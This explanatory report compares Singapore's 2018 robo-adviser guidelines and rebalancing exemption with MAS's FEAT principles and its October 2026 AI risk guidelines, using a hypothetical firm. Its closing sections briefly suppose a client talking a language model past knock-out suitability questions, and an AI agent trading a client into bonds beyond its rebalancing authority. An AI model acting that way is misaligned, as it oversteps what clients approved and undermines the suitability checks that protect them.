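Rebalancing counts as fund management when a firm does it at its own discretion. Before the 2018 regulations, a licensed financial adviser could manage a client's funds without a CMS licence only if the funds were unlisted and the client approved every transaction, which was hardly practical for an automated service. The regulations extended the exemption to listed funds and to exempt financial advisers such as banks, and removed the need for clients to approve each rebalancing trade.

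Suppose a client of Alder invests S$10,000, split 60/40 between a share fund and a bond fund. Shares rise by 30% and bonds stay flat, so shares now make up S$7,800 of her S$11,800, or about 66%. To restore the original mix, Alder can sell S$720 of the share fund and buy S$720 of the bond fund without asking her again.

It could not do so if its software rated shares as too expensive and sold S$1,900 of them to reach a 50/50 split. That would be a new investment decision, and Alder would need her approval for the trade or a CMS licence. Replacing the share fund with a cheaper one would also fall outside the relief as MAS explained it in 2017, because rebalancing leaves the portfolio's constituents unchanged.

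To use the exemption, Alder must first tell the client, in writing or otherwise, the scope, cost, frequency and method of the rebalancing and any other material terms. The client then gives written approval once, but Alder must notify her in writing before each rebalancing trade. The information disclosed at the start must still be correct on the day of the trade, so if Alder switches from quarterly to monthly rebalancing, it must inform her again and get new approval for the change.

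In 2017 MAS explained that the notice would give clients a chance to object. The regulations set no minimum period between the notice and the trade. An email sent one minute before the trade might satisfy the wording, but it would leave clients no real chance to object.

This exemption and the one for passing orders have more legal force than the guidelines because they are part of subsidiary legislation. MAS had planned to grant them case by case until it could amend the law. Under the amended regulations, any adviser who meets the conditions can rely on them. Singapore Statutes Online's consolidated *Securities and Futures (Licensing and Conduct of Business) Regulations* (2002) dates the amendments to 8 October 2018 and still contained other amendments from the same set after a January 2025 update. SingaporeLegalAdvice described the order-passing exemption as current in February 2026.

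### Entrants, audits and enforcement

Before MAS relaxed any requirements, it said in a June 2017 announcement, carried by Mondo Visione, that new entities had indicated that they wanted to offer robo-advice to retail investors. Pereire and Lin credit the big banks with leading the way, and several specialist platforms now operate alongside them. Established banks needed much less help with licensing than start-ups did, so the banks' entry is little evidence of whether the exemptions worked.

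MAS does not appear to have published a list of the firms it licensed under the track-record waiver. A CMS licence alone does not show whether its holder qualified in the ordinary way or through the waiver, so no one outside MAS can tell how many robo-advisers the waiver brought into the market.

There are no public results from the first-year audits and no published figures on how many applicants are turned away by the knock-out questions. There is also no public report of MAS penalising a robo-adviser for breaching the conditions of an exemption. The lack of reported penalties is only weak evidence that firms comply, because MAS may settle problems privately and a client with an unsuitable portfolio has little reason to complain while markets are rising.

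## How the guidelines compare with FEAT and the later AI risk guidelines

The 2018 guidelines apply to a small group of firms, but from October 2027 MAS will expect something similar of every financial institution that uses AI. The robo-adviser guidelines came before MAS's AI rules and overlap with them a good deal, but there is much less evidence that MAS based the later documents on the earlier ones.

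### The FEAT principles of November 2018

MAS released its principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) on 12 November 2018, about five weeks after the robo-adviser guidelines. The principles cover AI and data analytics in decisions about financial products and services, according to *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies. They apply to banks that score loan applications as well as to robo-advisers.

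FEAT has 14 principles, most of them one sentence long. *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from FIGI, an international programme on financial inclusion, reprints them all. Under the fairness principles, firms should not systematically disadvantage any group unless they can justify it, and should be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs.

Suppose a robo-adviser uses age and sex to set a client's risk profile. Age is easy to justify, because someone close to retirement has less time to recover from a loss. Sex is much harder to justify, because the firm already asks each client about risk directly in its questionnaire, even if it can cite research that women take less risk on average. A man and a woman of the same age, with the same savings, goals and answers, would get different portfolios for no good reason.

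FEAT also lets a client question a particular decision. She can ask what data the firm used about her and how it affected the result, and she can request a review, whereas the robo-adviser guidelines have the firm describe its algorithm to all clients in general terms. Individual explanations could help to catch faults. If a developer has entered the scores for one question backwards, a general description won't reveal the mistake, but an individual explanation would show a cautious client that her most cautious answer earned the highest score.

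Under FEAT, firms should "proactively raise management and Board awareness" of their use of AI, which is much weaker than making the board ultimately responsible for it. OpenGov Asia reports that MAS did not intend the principles to be prescriptive.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Meet FEAT* (2018), believed the FEAT principles were the first guidelines on AI and data analytics from any central bank or financial regulator. That may be right for AI in general, but the month before, MAS had issued more detailed guidelines on algorithms that give investment advice, and Australia's regulator had done the same in 2016.

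### The AI risk management guidelines of October 2026

MAS took much longer to produce general supervisory expectations for AI. In 2024, it reviewed how major banks were using AI, and it published an information paper that December. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists some of the good practices in it, including independent validation before deployment and monitoring afterwards. MAS encouraged all financial institutions to refer to these practices.

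The draft guidelines followed on 13 November 2025, and the consultation closed on 31 January 2026. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. It applies to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations. Institutions should strengthen oversight with clear accountabilities, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to their own risks. They should also manage AI risks across the life cycle, from choosing data and designing a system to testing, using and retiring it.

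Financial institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the AI risk management guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Digital Policy Alert describes the 2027 phase as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 phase as covering life-cycle controls and capabilities. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, so firms gained an extra year for the more technical requirements in Sections 5 and 6.

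### The three documents side by side

In the table below, "2017 proposal" marks points from MAS's consultation paper on robo-advice that may not be in the 2018 guidelines. "Draft" marks points from the November 2025 version of the AI guidelines, which MAS may have changed since. According to MLex (2025), the draft's controls included data management, testing and human oversight.

| Provision | Robo-adviser guidelines (October 2018) | FEAT (November 2018) | AI risk management guidelines (October 2026) |
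|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Firms that advise through a client-facing tool, whether or not it uses AI | AI and data analytics in decisions about financial products and services | All financial institutions and all forms of AI |
| Board accountability | Board and senior management are ultimately responsible and approve the tool's design | An "appropriate internal authority" approves the use; firms raise board awareness | Board and senior management oversee AI risks and set the firm's risk appetite |
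| Testing before launch | Firms run hypothetical client answers through the tool | No separate test; firms regularly validate data and models | Life-cycle controls by October 2028. Draft: these include testing |
| Monitoring and suspension | Firms need resources for monitoring and must disclose when they may halt the service. 2017 proposal: power to suspend advice after an error | Regular reviews; no provision on suspension | Firms manage risks across the life cycle. Draft: monitoring of AI in use |
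| Human review | 2017 proposal: a qualified adviser checks a sample of transactions | Clients can appeal and request a review | Draft: human oversight |
| Vendor tools | 2017 proposal: due diligence on the vendor; the adviser stays responsible | Firms are accountable for models from outside | Firms are accountable for third-party AI |
| Client disclosure | Written minimum list covering limits, overrides and material changes | Firms disclose their use of AI and explain decisions on request | Draft: transparency and explainability |
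| Fairness | No separate duty known; the 2017 proposal mentioned bias in algorithms | Firms justify any systematic disadvantage and their use of personal attributes | Draft: fairness among the life-cycle controls |

The robo-adviser guidelines are the most specific of the three on testing because MAS knew what kind of tool they would cover. For example, a test that compares clients' answers with the intended portfolio makes sense for a robo-adviser but would be useless for software that detects card fraud. The robo-adviser guidelines are the least specific on fairness, and a robo-advisory firm will find more guidance on it in FEAT.

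### What the AI guidelines add

MAS's 2018 expectations concerned one tool that a firm knew it had. A large bank may not know everywhere it uses AI, especially when a supplier adds it to existing software. The 2025 draft therefore asked institutions to identify their uses of AI and keep an inventory, which Pereire and Lin describe as a list of every AI use case within the firm.

ASIFMA (2026), the industry association, argued in its response to the draft that keeping a full record for every use would be an immense burden, and that low-risk uses should need only a few details. It also asked whether a firm would have to list AI agents separately if they ran on the same system. This concern was reasonable, since a firm might create hundreds of agents from one model. But a single entry for all of them could hide that one drafts meeting notes while another recommends investments.

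Once a firm has identified where it uses AI, it has to decide which uses deserve the most attention. Under the draft, a firm would assess each use's "risk materiality" by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the firm relied on it. ASIFMA wanted MAS to put less weight on complexity, because simple systems can do serious harm and complex ones may do little.

For robo-advisers, this argument leads to heavier supervision, which the industry association probably did not intend. A scoring questionnaire is among the simplest kinds of financial software, but the firm relies on it completely, and one mistake can affect thousands of clients. A rating that gave complexity a third of the weight would understate the tool's risk.

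The draft also proposed that institutions whose overall AI risk was material set up a dedicated committee drawn from several parts of the firm. ASIFMA opposed this, arguing that most institutions already had committees that could do the job. Neither Benicia Tan nor Xinhua mentions the committee among the final expectations. A start-up with 20 employees would gain little from one, because the same few people would sit on it and run the tool.

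Generative AI, which writes its own text or code, is the largest addition in practice. A 2018 robo-adviser could recommend the wrong fund, but generative AI can also invent facts, including funds that don't exist. Hogan Lovells lists such "hallucinations" among the risks behind the draft, along with security weaknesses and misuse of personal data.

### Resemblance and influence

FEAT came too soon after the robo-adviser guidelines to be a considered response to them. MAS developed it with a committee of senior industry figures, co-chaired by MAS's chief data officer, David Hardoon, and took comments from financial institutions, technology firms and academics. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018) carries the announcement, which links to an earlier 2018 statement about the start of that work. A committee could hardly have started after 9 October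 and finished by 12 November, so MAS was probably preparing both documents at once.

That announcement does not mention the robo-adviser guidelines. The Finextra copy of the October release credits the public consultation and MAS's dealings with the industry. Neither statement mentions people at MAS sharing ideas between the two projects, though they may well have done so.

RegTech Analyst's *MAS unveils new AI risk management guidelines* reports that MAS based its draft AI guidelines on the 2024 review of banks and on industry consultations. *Singapore*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, adds that MAS intended the guidelines to complement FEAT. Neither account mentions the robo-adviser guidelines, and no MAS document is known to cite them as a source for its AI rules.

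The shared features also have older origins. In 2011, US banking regulators published guidance on "model risk", the danger of relying on a faulty or misused financial model. It called for board oversight, independent validation, continued monitoring, checks on vendors' models and an inventory of models. MAS put its 2024 paper under the heading of AI model risk management, which suggests that earlier work on model risk influenced the AI guidelines more than the robo-adviser guidelines did. That influence would also explain why the AI guidelines call for an inventory, which the robo-adviser guidelines do not seem to do.

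Some of MAS's ideas on robo-advice had also appeared earlier, in Regulatory Guide 255, which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission issued in August 2016. The guide told firms to document how they tested their algorithms, prevent unauthorised changes to them, have a suitably qualified person review the advice, and be able to suspend the advice if they found an error. The three minimum monitoring processes that MAS proposed in June 2017 closely match these requirements.

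Malaysia's framework for digital investment managers, introduced in May 2017, sets similar duties for boards and similar requirements for testing. It appeared a month before MAS's consultation paper, so neither was likely the other's main source. Regulators in the region were dealing with the same new business at the same time, and all could read the Australian guide.

Bahrain offers much better evidence of influence. Its central bank's rules of April 2019 nearly copy MAS's 2017 wording, which independent drafting would not produce. These rules, which also cover robo-advisers, are the clearest example of the Singapore guidelines' influence, although they follow the 2017 consultation paper even though the final guidelines had been out for six months.

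The 2018 guidelines anticipated MAS's later AI rules in that MAS applied several of the same expectations to one kind of algorithm eight years earlier. Nobody has produced evidence that the guidelines shaped the later rules.

### A rule-based robo-adviser from October 2027

Reports of the October 2026 release mention no change to the robo-adviser guidelines, so both sets of guidelines will probably apply. Firms will have to work out which of their systems each set covers.

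Alder, the hypothetical firm that recommends ETF portfolios and holds only a financial adviser's licence, has a client-facing tool that scores a questionnaire by fixed rules. The 2018 guidelines cover that tool in full because their coverage depends on what a tool does for clients, not how it works. FEAT probably covers the tool too, since FEAT extends to data analytics.

The AI guidelines cover the tool only if it counts as AI. ASIFMA urged MAS to adopt the OECD's definition, under which an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations. A table of scores that Alder's staff wrote by hand involves little inference, although the OECD accepts that some AI systems run on rules written by people. ASIFMA also asked MAS to confirm that "basic automation" built into business processes would not count as high-risk, evidently because it feared a wide reading.

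The safest course for Alder is to list the tool in its inventory and record why it does or does not treat the tool as AI. This would take little extra work because the firm already has a written methodology, test results and board approval of the design.

Alder's other software may need more attention. Suppose Alder also uses a machine-learning system to spot suspicious logins and a chatbot to answer questions about fees. Neither recommends investments, so the 2018 guidelines on the client-facing tool largely don't apply to them. Alder's board will still need policies that cover them from October 2027, because both are clearly AI.

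The AI risk guidelines take effect in phases, and institutions have until October 2028 to put the life-cycle controls in place. For the first year, the 2018 guidelines will therefore remain the main source of detailed expectations about how a robo-adviser tests its tool. Launching an untested tool before October 2028 would still go against the 2018 guidelines.

Firms can draw on a toolkit that MAS released in March 2026, which includes a handbook and case studies. MAS developed it with a group of 24 institutions and other partners. The Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI four days after the toolkit, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. A bank that runs a robo-adviser can use the same systems for both the robo-adviser guidelines and the AI risk guidelines. An independent start-up will have fewer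 people to manage its AI, though it will also use AI in fewer ways.

### A conversational AI adviser

Both sets of guidelines would apply in full to a licensed firm that let clients discuss their investments with a large language model, because the service would count as both digital advice and AI. The draft AI guidelines singled out AI in critical business lines and regulated activities when describing high-risk uses. ASIFMA asked whether every use in a regulated activity would be high-risk, but investment advice from a chatbot would almost certainly qualify either way.

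Testing is the main difficulty. A firm can use a computer to test every combination of answers to a short questionnaire, but it can test only a sample of conversations with a language model, because conversations are open-ended and the model may give different answers to the same question.

Suppose the model gives seriously unsuitable advice in one conversation out of 1,000. If the firm tests 1,000 conversations, it has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Testing 3,000 reduces that to about 5%. If the firm then holds 100,000 conversations with clients, it should expect around 100 containing such advice. The firm therefore has to rely much more on monitoring after launch than it would with a fixed questionnaire.

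The firm could avoid much of this by using the model only to talk with the client and turn what he says into answers, while fixed rules score those answers and choose the portfolio. The firm could then test the rules exhaustively, as the 2018 guidelines intend, and sample conversations to check that the model records answers correctly. It should also keep the knock-out questions outside the model's control, because a client who has admitted that he cannot afford a loss might otherwise get the model to continue.

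Free conversation also weakens the case for the 2018 relief from asking about income and debts. A client chatting with the tool may mention, without being asked, that he owes S$10,000 on a credit card. The firm then has that information, and a tool that ignored it because it had no field for debts would be hard to defend under section 27 of the Financial Advisers Act.

Most firms would rent the model from a large AI company. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. ASIFMA had asked MAS to limit the guidelines to AI that an institution buys directly, and this wording suggests MAS did not adopt that limit. A change to the rented model could be a "material adjustment" that the robo-adviser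 must disclose to clients. The firm would want the right to stay on an older version while it repeats its tests.

### Agents that act for clients

An AI agent can carry out tasks, such as gathering documents or placing orders, as well as converse. In July 2026 MAS proposed a framework of safeguards for agents in financial services. Agents used in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). Firms were already using agents to review documents and produce personalised insights for customers.

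The final AI guidelines cover agents, but Benicia Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. In November 2026, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, announced three national AI missions for financial services, including one on safe transactions by agents (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

Singapore's licensing rules already restrict what an AI agent could do for a robo-adviser's clients. If Alder replaced its rebalancing software with an agent that moved a client into bonds because it predicted a market crash, the trade would go beyond rebalancing. Alder would then need the client's approval for the trade or a fund management licence, however well it had tested the agent.
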